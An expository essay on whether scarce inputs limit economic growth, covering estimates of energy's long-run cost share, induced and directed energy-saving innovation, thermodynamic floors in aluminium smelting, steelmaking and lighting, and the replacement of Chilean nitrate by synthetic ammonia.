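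The estimate later fell much further. In *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) put fossil energy's long-run share at a little below 10%. They calculate that the share would go to 100% without innovation directed at saving energy, because energy use eventually declines and, at an elasticity close to 0, capital and labour cannot make up for the decline. In the version published in 2021 under the same title, they call the long-run share "modest."

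The theory behind the share stayed the same. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, repeat that it depends only on how much capital/labour efficiency the economy must sacrifice to improve energy efficiency. The estimate of that sacrifice is what changed. They reuse the parameters from the 2021 article, in which the yearly growth rates are

g_A = 0.016 × n^0.92 and g_E = 0.19 × (1 − n)^0.92

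where n is the fraction of research that goes into saving capital and labour. If all research went to capital and labour, A would grow by 1.6% a year. If it all went to energy, A_E would grow by 19% a year. In the long run about 85% of research goes to capital and labour, and at that point each point of growth in A that the economy gives up yields about 13.6 points of growth in A_E. This makes energy saving about eleven times as cheap as in the 2012 estimate.

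| Version | Energy source | Growth in A_E gained per point of growth in A given up | Long-run cost share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Finite fossil stock | 1.23 points | 45% |
| 2012 | Alternative source at constant labour cost | 1.23 points | 29% |
| 2019 | Fossil energy | about 9 points, to match the share | a little below 10% |
| 2021 parameters | Finite fossil stock | about 13.6 points | about 7% |
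| 2019, without directed innovation | Fossil energy | no trade-off available | 100% |

The method of estimation differs too. The 45% came from fitting a line to smoothed yearly growth rates. A slide presentation of *Finite Resources and the World Economy* shows the frontier as a curve estimated from growth before, during and after the oil crises. Both estimates use largely the same US history, so the more than sixfold difference in the predicted share comes mostly from how the same researchers interpreted it.

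The disagreement is about how much energy saving contributed to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. After 1973, annual growth in energy-saving productivity (A_E) rose by about 2.3 percentage points. At the 2012 slope, this would have lowered annual growth in other productivity (A) by 1.9 points, more than A's average growth. With the 2021 parameters, the reduction would have been only about 0.15 points. The high share is therefore right only if energy saving was the main reason other productivity growth slowed.

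Energy saving seems unlikely to have caused the slowdown in A, which began slightly before the first oil shock. Oil shocks also cause recessions, which can depress measured productivity even if researchers don't change what they work on, and a simple regression would wrongly attribute this effect to energy saving. Känzig and Williamson adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and find only a weak correlation between the growth of the two technologies. They also find that sudden improvements in energy-saving technology slow other technology only briefly, so they doubt that energy saving explains the slowdown. However, they find that a rise in energy prices holds back capital/labour-saving technology, which is consistent with the idea of a frontier.

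International data show even less sign of a trade-off. *Fossil energy in economic growth* (Semieniuk, 2016) covers countries that account for more than 95% of world output between 1950 and 2012. Fossil energy use per worker rose about as fast as output per worker, and there was no trade-off between growth in labour productivity and growth in energy productivity. A frontier could still exist, because a country with more research capacity can improve both at once, which hides the trade-off. But the finding is another reason to treat 45% as too high. A share below 10% is more plausible, though the estimates are too unstable to support a precise figure.

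### Can output keep growing on less and less energy?

In all of these versions, energy stays necessary, but innovation erodes the bottleneck and output has no ceiling. In the finite-stock versions, the economy has to burn a little less fuel every year, whereas a fixed yearly supply would let it keep fuel use constant. With the 2021 parameters, energy use falls by 1.5% a year in the long run and output per unit of energy rises by 3.4%, so output grows by about 1.9%.

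The result depends on the assumption that energy efficiency can rise for ever. Like Kennedy's frontier, the growth formulas above imply that savings never get harder to find. After two centuries at these rates, the economy would produce about 40 times as much with a twentieth of the energy, so each unit of energy would support more than 800 times as much output. In the US data from 1949 to 2009, A_E rose only about two-and-a-half-fold. Hassler and colleagues admitted in 2012 that using historical research patterns to predict the future is "a leap of faith". Data on prices and cost shares cannot show whether physical limits and diminishing returns allow such growth in efficiency.

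Hassler and colleagues also offer an explanation for why there was so little energy saving before 1973. In their simulation, energy starts out abundant relative to capital, so research goes mostly into capital and labour. Oil use rises for 46 years to keep up with the growing capital stock, then declines. They chose the starting point to illustrate the mechanism, so the 46-year figure does not test the model. Still, the simulation shows that even an input that firms need in fixed proportions does not limit growth until other inputs have caught up with it, so a long period without energy savings is not evidence that such savings are impossible.

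Casey reaches a similar long-run result from different assumptions. In his putty-clay model, a machine's energy needs are fixed once it is in operation, but research can make the next generation of machines either more energy-efficient or more productive in other ways. When energy becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, firms shift research toward energy efficiency. In the long run, energy's share of spending stays constant, even though firms can't substitute other inputs for energy in the short run.

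Casey assumes that energy never runs out but that the cost of extracting it rises without limit. Energy use then rises in the long run instead of falling, so the prediction that growth can continue does not depend on a particular view of reserves. But because energy's share of spending stays constant while its price keeps rising, output per unit of energy has to rise as fast as the price, which means that efficiency must also improve without limit.

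The adjustment is slow in Casey's model. He compares it with a standard Cobb-Douglas model, in which firms can replace energy with capital and labour immediately. If the same taxes raise energy prices in both, his model predicts 24% more energy use over the following century than the Cobb-Douglas model does. Two economies with the same long-run elasticity can therefore differ for decades in how much of a scarce input they need.

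Hassler and colleagues extend the finite-resource model by adding a renewable source that can replace oil, with an elasticity of substitution above 1 between the two. Oil's share of energy falls towards zero, but energy as a whole remains necessary and keeps a share of income similar to that in the model with oil alone. The extension removes the bottleneck in oil but not the one in energy, so whether a bottleneck has been removed depends on how broadly one defines the input.

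### Did high prices cause the savings?

The change in 1973 looks like a textbook case of induced innovation, and some evidence from individual technologies supports this. Casey cites several studies that link high energy prices to more patents for energy-saving inventions and to more efficient household appliances. But comparing one country before and after one date cannot show how much of the later saving was due to prices.

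To separate the causes, Känzig and Williamson built a statistical model of the US economy from 1949 to 2022 and divided its unexpected movements into several kinds of shock. They first isolated the shock that best explains energy prices four years ahead. From what remained, they isolated the shock that best explains capital/labour-saving technology ten years ahead, and then the one that best explains energy-saving technology over the same horizon. They interpret this last shock as breakthroughs in energy saving unrelated to energy prices.

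In Känzig and Williamson's model, a typical price shock raises energy prices by nearly 10%. Energy-saving technology improves in response, but only after a delay, and output falls in the meantime. After eight years, price shocks account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology, while sudden efficiency gains that are independent of prices are the largest single source. Känzig and Williamson call the price shocks of the 1970s "a crucial impetus", but price-independent gains explain much of the variation in the 1990s and early 2000s. Patent data support this, because a surge in green patents that energy prices do not explain has very similar effects to a sudden efficiency gain in the model.

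This weakens the causal explanation but does not refute it. The efficiency shock is constructed to explain as much as possible of what the other two shocks leave unexplained, and Känzig and Williamson acknowledge that its large role "arises naturally" from this. Their estimate of one third also refers to unexpected variation, so it does not mean that prices caused a third of all the energy saved since 1973. If inventors respond to high prices with a lag of decades, or if the oil crises led to public research that produced results much later, the model could classify the resulting efficiency gains as independent of prices.

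Experience outside the United States also suggests that expensive energy is not enough to bring about energy-saving innovation. The oil shocks hit all importing countries, but their responses differed. According to *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), energy-saving technology in Japan, Finland and the United Kingdom advanced in the 1980s and then stagnated, while in Germany and Sweden it advanced mainly in the 1990s. In the Netherlands and Portugal it declined. In the United States, the study finds that the rise began after the mid-1980s, when energy prices had already fallen, rather than in 1973. The elasticity the study assumes can change even the direction of the trend, so the timing is less certain than the differences between countries.

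If much of the energy saving had causes other than prices, the long-run cost share is also less certain. To estimate the frontier, Hassler and colleagues have to assume that the economy moved along it when energy became expensive. A breakthrough that arrives for other reasons shifts the frontier itself. A line fitted to the observed growth rates then reflects both kinds of change, so its slope no longer measures what the economy gives up to save energy.

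Sudden gains may also matter less in the long run than over eight years. Casey simulates a one-time improvement in energy efficiency that comes from outside the model. Energy use drops at first, but so does the incentive for further research. Later efficiency gains are therefore smaller, energy use rises above what it would otherwise have been, and cumulative energy use ends up unchanged. If Casey is right, breakthroughs mostly bring forward savings that high prices would have induced anyway. Känzig and Williamson's ten-year horizon is too short to test this.

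Economists also disagree about whether greater efficiency lowers an economy's total energy use. In Känzig and Williamson's model, energy consumption falls after an efficiency gain while output rises. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) instead finds that higher energy use cancels almost all of the savings within about three years. Moench and Soofi Siavash, in *Energy-Saving Technology Shocks, Emissions, and the Macroeconomy*, similarly find that emissions per person fall at first and then return to their earlier level, because GDP grows strongly and the extra output needs fuel. A full rebound defeats the aim of burning less fuel, but it is what a producer with a fixed energy supply wants, because the energy saved on each unit of output goes into making more of it.

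## Do physical floors and diminishing returns stop the saving of an input?

The models of the US energy economy let output per unit of energy rise without limit. Economists have argued about such assumptions since 1972, when *The Limits to Growth*, a report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, warned that finite resources would end economic growth. The assumption could fail because physical laws set a floor, the least amount of an input that a given task requires. Even without a floor, it could fail in practice because each further saving takes more research than the last. A floor caps the output that a fixed supply of the input can produce, while the rising research requirement only slows the growth of that output.

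### Can an economy grow for ever on a finite stock?

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz each took up the question in 1974 by adding a natural resource to the standard model of economic growth and assuming that output is impossible without it. The stock is finite, so annual use has to keep falling towards zero.

Their answers were nonetheless optimistic, according to Baumgärtner's (2003) summary in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*. Solow showed that people could keep consumption constant for ever. Stiglitz showed that with technical progress consumption could even grow exponentially. Dasgupta and Heal found that on the best path the remaining stock shrinks towards zero but never runs out.

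Technical progress has to be fast enough, however. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function of capital K and the resource R:

Y = A × K^(1−α) × R^α

Here α is the resource's cost share and A is the general level of technology, which grows at a rate g. The elasticity of substitution is 1, so a rise in A has the same effect as a rise in the productivity of the resource alone at a rate of g/α. Di Maria and Valente (2008), in *Hicks meets Hotelling*, restate Stiglitz's condition in these terms. Consumption can avoid a long-run decline only if

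g/α ≥ d

where d is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing. More impatient people run the stock down faster. At the borderline, where consumption just holds steady, use of the resource falls at the rate d, so its productivity has to rise at the same rate to make up for the loss.

If total factor productivity (A) grows by 0.5% a year and the resource accounts for a tenth of costs, technology in effect saves 5% of the resource a year. This is above a discount rate of 2%, so consumption can keep growing. If the resource accounts for half of costs, the same progress saves only 1% a year, and consumption eventually declines.

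William Baumol made the optimistic case in 1986, arguing that people should measure a resource by what it can still produce, and that this effective stock can grow while the physical stock shrinks. If a country has 100 tonnes of a metal, uses 1 tonne a year and learns to get 2% more out of each tonne, the 99 tonnes left after a year can do as much as about 101 tonnes could before.

All these results need technology that saves the resource. With a Cobb-Douglas function, any improvement counts as saving it. But if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and all invention goes into capital, the resource still limits output. Di Maria and Valente therefore asked whether profit-seeking firms would choose to save the resource. They found that in any state of steady growth, all net technical progress goes into saving it. Drandakis and Phelps had found the same for labour in the 1960s, but their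 model had a fixed labour force rather than a shrinking flow of a resource.

Di Maria and Valente's model explains the direction of research, but Nordhaus's objection to Kennedy's frontier applies to it too. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Direction of Technical Change in Capital-Resource Economies* (2006), the growth rate of resource-saving technology depends on how many scientists work on it and how fast old inventions become obsolete, but not on how much of the resource past inventions have already saved.

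Past trends can also mislead, because scarcity could still slow growth after decades in which energy became less important. *Fueling growth when oil peaks* (Andre and Smulders, 2014) seeks to explain why economies came to depend less on fossil energy after the Second World War even as its supply grew. Its model combines research for profit with forward-looking owners who decide when to sell a finite stock of energy. The model produces the postwar pattern during a transition, and the paper examines the long run separately to see whether the trends can last.

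### Why did critics appeal to physics?

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who brought thermodynamics into economics in 1971, thought the standard production function was incompatible with the laws of nature. One of his complaints was that it treats two kinds of input alike. Flour becomes part of a loaf, while the baker and the oven, which he called funds, transform the flour but do not end up in the bread. The function lets more bakers and ovens make up for less flour, without limit. His student Herman Daly mocked this as a recipe for a bigger cake that calls for a bigger bowl and faster stirring but no more ingredients.

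Dasgupta and Heal, who were among the optimists, showed in a 1979 textbook that the conservation of matter and energy restricts how far labour and capital can replace materials. But most growth models went on assuming that output per unit of the resource has no upper limit. A stronger version of this assumption, called an Inada condition, is that the extra output from one more unit of the resource becomes infinite as its use approaches zero. P. Barelli and S. de Abreu Pessôa showed in 2003 that such conditions force a production function towards the Cobb-Douglas form at the extremes. Models that assume them therefore also assume an elasticity of substitution close to 1 where the input is scarcest.

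Baumgärtner shows that conservation of mass can rule this out. Let R be the mass of a material that goes into production, Y the mass of the product, and f the smallest fraction of the product that has to consist of that material. Whatever goes in must come out, either in the product or as waste:

R = f × Y + material in the waste

The waste cannot be negative, so f × Y is at most R, which means that

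Y/R ≤ 1/f

If a kilogram of a good has to contain 100 grams of a material, f is 0.1, and a kilogram of the material can never yield more than 10 kilograms of the good. More workers or better machines can reduce waste to zero but cannot raise output past this limit. An iron screw is the extreme case, with an f of 1.

An economy can switch between materials and between products, and Baumgärtner allows for this by adding a second stage of production. Producers first make many intermediate goods from all the chemical elements, then combine them into one final good, with no restriction on substitution. The limit still holds for every material that the final good contains, but not for materials such as catalysts, which help in production without ending up in the product, or for services that contain no material. He concludes that economists need to study limits to growth separately for each material.

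The argument is sound but narrower than it looks. If a material makes up a millionth of a product's mass, the limit is a million kilograms of product per kilogram of material, which few producers would ever notice. The limit also applies to the mass of output, while economic growth is measured in value, and a kilogram of watches can be worth far more than a kilogram of screws. Conservation of mass even supports the optimists in one respect, because the iron in a scrapped car still exists and is reusable. The formula limits how many screws can exist at once from a given amount of iron, but not the total made from it over the centuries, as long as people can afford to collect and sort the scrap.

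Energy differs on that last point. Burning a tonne of coal destroys no energy, but it turns a concentrated source into scattered heat that can do little further work. Georgescu-Roegen's criticism centred on this irreversibility. Changes such as melting a metal or splitting an ore into metal and oxygen also take a minimum amount of energy, which chemists can calculate and no improvement in technique can lower.

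A floor is much more damaging when the supply is a finite stock than when it is a steady flow. If each unit of output needs at least 2 units of an input and 100 arrive every year, output can stay at 50 a year for ever. Innovation can still erode the bottleneck, but the floor stops output from rising above 50 a year, a ceiling that would not otherwise exist. If the economy instead has a stock of 1,000 units that it cannot reuse, it can make at most 500 units of output in total, so yearly output must eventually fall towards zero. The results of Solow and Stiglitz do not hold in that case.

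### How does a floor differ from research that gets more expensive?

Suppose a task needs 10 units of an input per unit of output today, and its physical floor is 2. The excess over the floor is 8, and inventors reduce that excess by 5% a year, continuously. After t years the requirement is

2 + 8 × e^(−0.05t)

The excess halves about every 14 years. On a fixed supply of the input, output changes as follows.

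| Year | Input requirement | Output, relative to the start | Growth of output that year | Largest further gain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 4.0% | 5 times |
| 14 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.3% | 3 times |
| 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 2 times |
| 42 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.7% | 1.5 times |
| 56 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.0% | 1.25 times |
| 100 | 2.05 | 4.9 | 0.1% | 1.03 times |

Output can never exceed 5 times its starting level. The inventors always remove the same share of the excess, but less and less of it remains.

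The floor would be hard to detect in the early data. By year 14, the requirement would have fallen from 10 to 6. Without a floor, a steady decline of 4% a year would have brought it to about 5.7, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. The difference would be clear by year 42, when the requirement would be 3 units with the floor and 1.9 without it. Someone who knows the floor from physics can predict the slowdown decades before it shows up in the data.

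Suppose instead that there is no floor, but each halving of the requirement takes twice as much research as the one before. A fixed team that needs 10 years for the first halving needs 20 for the second and 40 for the third. Output doubles by year 10, then reaches 4 times its starting level by year 30 and 8 times by year 70. It has no ceiling, but its growth slows almost as it would near a floor. If the team doubles in size after every halving, each halving takes 10 years and growth never slows. In the first example, extra researchers could not prevent the slowdown, because they would only bring output closer to its ceiling of 5 sooner.

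There is good evidence that research gets harder in this way. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several technologies with the amount of research behind them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found a similar pattern in the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, where progress means using less land per tonne. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

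These findings contradict the assumption that a fixed team can save the same percentage every year, but they are not evidence of a floor. Chips and crops kept improving at a fairly steady rate because companies and governments kept adding researchers. In these cases, an input requirement can keep falling at that rate only while research effort keeps growing. If that effort stops growing, the bottleneck still erodes, but more and more slowly.

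A slowdown in savings could come from a physical floor, from research that has become too expensive, or from a weaker incentive once the input makes up a small share of costs. Telling these apart requires knowing how far the current technique is from the floor.

### How close are real industries to their floors?

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2016) compares four levels of energy use in manufacturing. Current typical is what plants use on average, and state of the art is what they would use with the best existing technology. The practical minimum is what they would use if technologies still under development worldwide succeeded and companies adopted them. The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy possible under ideal conditions, which commercial plants usually cannot reach. Only the thermodynamic minimum is a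 physical floor, since the practical minimum can fall as people develop new ideas for saving energy.

Aluminium smelting has an unusually long record of electricity use because the industry still uses the process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult patented in 1886. An electric current passes through molten salts containing dissolved alumina (aluminium oxide). The oxygen combines with a carbon electrode, and liquid aluminium collects at the bottom. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007), the first commercial cells used more than 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of metal. A typical cell used 18.5 to 19 in 1948 and 12.9 to 13.5 in 1999.

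The floor for this process is 5.99 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Of that, 5.11 drives the chemical reaction, 0.49 replaces heat that the reaction absorbs, and 0.39 heats and melts the metal. The typical cell of 1999 used about 2.2 times the floor, down from 3.1 times in 1948 and nearly 7 times at the start. These figures imply that the excess over the floor shrank by roughly 1.6% a year until 1948 and by 1.1% a year over the next half-century. At the later rate, the excess takes more than 60 years to halve.

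The aluminum industry had reason to save more electricity, which makes up about a third of its production costs. The way cells lose the remaining energy limits further savings. The energy a cell uses depends on current and voltage. In the first cells, only 75% to 78% of the current produced metal. Modern cells reach 96%, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Voltage offers more room, because a cell runs at about 4.6 volts while the reaction needs only 1.2.

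Much of the extra voltage pushes current through the 4 to 5 centimetres of molten salt between the electrode and the metal. Moving the two closer together would save electricity, but magnetic forces make waves in the liquid metal, and a wave that touches the electrode causes a short circuit. The salt's resistance also supplies heat that keeps the bath molten, so a cell with a smaller gap would need better insulation or another heat source. But operators rely on heat loss to freeze a protective crust onto the walls.

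Smelters also face the trade-off that the innovation possibility frontier describes. Running less current through each square centimetre of electrode saves energy, but each cell then produces less metal, so the company needs more cells and workers. Between 1948 and 1999 the industry cut this current density by about a third. Labour still fell from 5–8 hours per tonne to 1.7, because other inventions saved more labour than the lower current density added.

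Recent progress looks slow. *Domestic Electrolytic Aluminum Production Remained Stable in the First Half of 2025* (2025), a report from the Chinese commodity data company SunSirs, puts the one-year fall in the average power use of China's smelters at 0.4%. China makes more than half of the world's aluminium.

The slowdown is clearer in steelmaking. The industry's energy use fell from about 50 gigajoules per tonne in the 1960s to 20.95 in 2024, according to *Energy use in steelmaking*, a summary by worldsteel, the industry's international association. But it barely changed between 2021 and 2024. It was 21.04 in 2021, according to worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2024 report* (2024), then 21.01 in 2022 and 21.30 in 2023, according to worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025).

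Part of the reason is that the large savings came from replacing whole stages of production. In the United States, steelmakers abandoned the open-hearth furnace and began to cast steel continuously instead of pouring it into ingots and reheating them. A change like that saves a lot of energy once. When nearly every plant has made it, average energy use stops falling until someone finds another stage to replace.

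Steelmaking overall still uses well above the minimum energy physically required. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes roughly 7 gigajoules per tonne of iron. Making steel from ore takes more than three times as much. *Iron and steel*, an overview by the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives 23.13 gigajoules per tonne for steel from ore reduced with natural gas or coal without melting, and slightly more for the usual blast furnace route.

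The distance from the floor varies greatly between stages. Fruehan and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, calculated that making liquid iron in a blast furnace released 1,447 to 1,559 kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne, against an absolute minimum of 1,091. Carbon is both the fuel and the substance that removes the oxygen, so emissions are a fair guide to energy use. This central step was therefore only 33% to 43% above its floor a quarter of a century ago. Cold rolling, which presses finished steel into thin sheets, used 1.0 to 1.4 gigajoules per tonne, at least 50 times the 0.02 they calculated as its minimum. But even a perfect rolling mill would save at most 1.4 gigajoules out of a total of more than 20.

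Lighting has improved far more than either metal. In a 1996 history, Nordhaus estimated that a tallow candle gave less than 0.1 lumens (a measure of visible light) per watt, Edison's lamp of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave 68. The best household LED lamps now give a little over 200. The floor on energy use depends on the human eye, which is most sensitive to green. A perfect source of pure green light would give 683 lumens per watt, but white light must include colours that the eye sees less well. The physicist Thomas Murphy calculated in 2012 that a perfect white source would give between 250 and 370, depending on how strictly one defines white.

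| Task | Early requirement | Recent requirement | Physical floor | Recent requirement as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminium from alumina, kWh of electricity per kg | more than 40 (late 1880s) | about 13.2 (1999) | 5.99 | 2.2 |
| Making steel, GJ per tonne | about 50 (1960s) | 20.95 (2024) | about 7 from ore | about 3 |
| White light, watt-hours per 1,000 lumen-hours | about 13,000 (tallow candle, 1800) | about 5 (best LED lamps) | 2.7 to 4 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

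Steel's multiple is only approximate, because the world average includes steel made from scrap, which has a much lower floor. But none of these requirements can fall by more than a factor of about three unless the task changes. Lighting shows why a long run of rapid progress is weak evidence about the future. The energy needed for a given amount of light fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in two centuries, but the best lamps are now so close to the floor that their energy use cannot halve again.

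### How much could the whole economy save?

Timothy Gutowski, an engineer at MIT, and colleagues asked in 2013 whether the world could halve the energy it uses to make materials by 2050 while doubling production. That would require 75% less energy per tonne. They studied steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium, and assumed far more recycling. They also assumed that every plant would adopt the best technology, and then technologies still in development, whatever the cost. MIT News reports that even in their most aggressive scenario, energy use per tonne fell by only about 50%. With a fixed energy supply, that would let industry make about twice as much material, rather than the four times as much that a 75% cut would allow.

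Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011), in *Reducing energy demand*, estimated a much larger saving. They found that feasible design changes could save 73% of the energy the world uses, so the same energy could provide 3.7 times as much service. Most of the difference arises because Gutowski and his colleagues held tonnes of material constant, whereas Cullen and colleagues held constant services such as transport, light and food. Their estimate covers passive systems, their term for the buildings, vehicles and equipment in which people finally use energy. It excludes further improvements to engines and boilers, which would add to the saving.

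Some of their assumptions were demanding. New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011) lists cars that weigh at most 300 kilograms, walls with 30 centimetres of insulation, and lids on saucepans. Allwood admitted that such light cars would be at risk in collisions with today's heavier ones. But Nick Eyre, an energy researcher at Oxford, thought some assumptions were too cautious, because architects can already design buildings that need less heat than the standard Cullen and colleagues treated as the limit. The 73% is therefore a practical estimate, and the true floor is lower.

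A more recent national estimate of the possible saving is smaller. *Energy demand reduction options for meeting national zero emission targets* (2022) finds that the United Kingdom could cut its energy demand by 52% between 2020 and 2050, to 40 gigajoules per person, without reducing people's quality of life. The world average is 55. The estimate includes changes that a country could make within thirty years, so it provides less evidence about what is physically possible.

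These estimates allow a two- to fourfold gain from better techniques for today's tasks, far less than the 800-fold gain over two centuries that the models of Hassler and colleagues imply. For the models to be right, most of the growth would have to come from things that people value more but that take no more energy to make.

### What do world totals show?

The world economy uses less energy per unit of output every year. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy intensity of world GDP fell by about 2% a year in the 2010s but by only about 1% in 2024. Material use per unit of output has fallen more slowly. The UN's International Resource Panel estimates in *Global Resources Outlook 2024* that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and more than 100 billion a year by the early 2020s. World output grew nearly fivefold over the same half-century, so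 material use per unit of GDP fell by only around 30%.

These trends reflect changes in what the world produces as well as the average speed at which techniques improve. The mix can change even within a single industry. IRENA puts the share of steel made from scrap in electric furnaces at 21%. As an illustration, if steel from ore took 24 gigajoules per tonne and steel from scrap took 10, raising the scrap share from 20% to 40% would cut the average by 13%, from 21.2 to 18.4, without any improvement in either process.

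Trade distorts national figures in a similar way. A country that closes its smelters and imports the metal appears to need less energy and ore, but its people may use as much metal as before. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues corrected for this in *The Material Footprint of Nations* (2015) by assigning raw materials to the countries where people consume the final products. They found that much of the apparent saving disappeared in several rich economies, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. Across countries, a 10% higher GDP went with a roughly 6% larger material footprint.

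Rising demand affects a different figure, the total amount used. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas examined 57 materials and products in 2017 and found no case of the hoped-for "dematerialization", in which technical progress reduces total use. If a technique cuts the input needed per unit by 5% a year but sales of the product grow by 7% a year, total use of the input still rises by about 2% a year. Hasanbeigi and Springer (2025), in *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025*, report that world aluminium production more than doubled between 2000 and 2024, so the industry's total energy use kept rising despite modest gains in efficiency.

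Like the rebound in energy use, such findings matter a great deal for climate policy but have little bearing on bottlenecks. The relevant figure for a bottleneck is the amount of the input required per unit of output, which fell in many of these industries.

Changes in the mix of products might still let the economy as a whole grow past the floors of individual tasks. If steel output hits a ceiling, for example, GDP can keep growing through software. How far it can grow this way depends on the elasticity of substitution between products. If people readily accept more software in place of more buildings, the ceiling on steel hardly matters. If they want both in fairly fixed proportions, steel becomes expensive, takes a growing share of spending and holds back the whole economy. We can't tell from world totals which case is closer to the truth, because steel, energy and most other materials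 have never been in truly fixed supply.

### Can people get below a floor by changing the task?

The floor on the energy needed to produce aluminium depends on whether one counts the energy in the carbon electrode. The floor is 5.99 kilowatt-hours per kilogram with a carbon electrode and 9.03 without one, because carbon supplies part of the energy as it burns. The lower figure excludes the energy in the carbon. The Department of Energy calculates that making the electrode takes at least 4.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, including the energy content of the raw material. A carbon electrode therefore helps a smelter that is short of electricity, but not one that is short of energy of all kinds.

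Recycling changes the task more radically, because melting down old cans does not require separating aluminium from oxygen, the step that accounts for most of the floor. The World Economic Forum puts the energy needed for new aluminium at around 70 gigajoules per tonne and for recycled aluminium at 5% of that, or about 3.5. The floor for smelting from alumina converts to about 21.6 gigajoules per tonne, so recycling uses about a sixth of what the best conceivable smelter would need. But recycling depends on metal that has already been smelted, so it cannot by itself supply an economy that needs more aluminium every year than it throws away.

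The task can also change at the consumer's end. The energy a driver needs to get somewhere depends on the weight of the car. *Industry 1.61803* (2017), an article on how industry could manage with less material, estimates that industry can save at most about 27% of the energy it uses per unit of output, and only slowly and at high cost. But it describes "tremendous potential for energy saving" if companies deliver today's services in a different form. For example, a car half as heavy needs roughly half the steel, even if steel mills become no more efficient.

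Redefining a task works only as far as people accept the new version as a substitute. A 300-kilogram car carries passengers just as far, but its owner may not feel safe in it. A thermodynamic floor is exact for a fully specified task, such as making a kilogram of molten aluminium at 960°C from alumina at room temperature. Nobody can calculate a floor as confidently for a broad aim such as mobility or comfort, because nobody can list all the ways of achieving it.

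## When has a scarce input dropped out altogether?

Some ways to meet a broad aim need none of the scarce input. Improving an existing process only erodes the bottleneck, but a company that switches to one of these alternatives removes it, even if the old process could never have run without some minimum amount of the input.

The two responses compete with each other. Suppose a product takes 10 grams of a scarce metal and $60 worth of everything else, while another process makes the same product without the metal for $100. The switch pays once the metal costs more than $4 a gram. If engineers learn to manage with 5 grams, it pays only above $8. In general,

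price at which switching pays = (cost of the alternative − other costs of the old process) / amount of the input needed

Savings within the old process can therefore delay the metal's removal. But the alternative also caps the metal's price, because buyers switch to it if the metal becomes too expensive.

### Chilean nitrate

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned in *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world would soon run short of wheat. Wheat cannot use the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. It needs "fixed" nitrogen, nitrogen combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrates. According to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate* (2014), nitrate from the desert of northern Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used in the 1890s. Chile exported about 1.2 million tons a year, and cautious local experts expected the good ore to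 last 20 to 30 years at that rate. Crookes calculated that farmers would need another 12 million tons a year within three decades, which would exhaust the deposits in about four years, even on a generous estimate of their size.

He already knew of an alternative. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes the nitrogen in air burn and form nitric acid. Using later measurements by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he estimated that a ton of nitrate made this way would cost £26 with electricity from steam engines but at most £5 with power from Niagara Falls, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate. No company had yet made a profit from the method.

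Several rival methods followed, and *Nitrogen* (1920), an article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, covers four chemical processes for fixing nitrogen from the air. The most successful method, which differed from the one Crookes had proposed, came from the German chemist Fritz Haber, who in 1909 built an apparatus that made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. The chemical company BASF bought his patents and tested more than 2,500 catalysts before it developed an iron-based one in 1910 (Pattabathula and Richardson, 2016, *Introduction to Ammonia Production*). Commercial production began in September 1913.

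The First World War then made the feared shortage real, at least for Germany. Germany had bought a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913, but the Allied blockade cut its purchases to zero from 1915. Synthetic ammonia kept its farms and explosives factories supplied. World figures for the year to June 1928, from a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past (1929), imply that synthetic processes provided 53% of fixed nitrogen and Chile 24%. Most of the rest was a by-product of processing coal. The first ammonia plant came 15 years after Crookes's warning, and synthetic nitrogen became the main source about 30 years after it.

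Chile never ran out of nitrate. A new extraction process could use ore with only 8% nitrate, less than half the previous minimum, though Crookes had reported that hardly anyone expected the poorer ore to be worth working. Time's 1930 article *Nitrate Trust* put the remaining reserve at 400 million tonnes. The US Geological Survey recorded exports of about 2.5 million tonnes in 1912, and at that rate the reserve would have lasted roughly 160 years. Chilean nitrate lost its market because synthetic nitrogen was cheaper. The expected shortage had helped start the search for synthetic nitrogen, which remained in use after people stopped expecting a shortage.

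Crookes had worried that chemists might be "simply shifting difficulties a little further back", and in part they were. Making ammonia takes hydrogen and a lot of heat. BASF's workers first got the hydrogen by passing steam over glowing coke (BASF, 2013). The International Energy Agency estimates that just over 70% of ammonia production now relies on natural gas, and that ammonia production takes about 2% of the energy the world's final users consume. Gas makes up most of the costs of the plants that use it. In 2026, disrupted shipping and conflict in the Middle East pushed urea, a fertiliser made from ammonia, to its highest price since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. So the bottleneck in nitrate is gone, but farmers now depend on energy instead.

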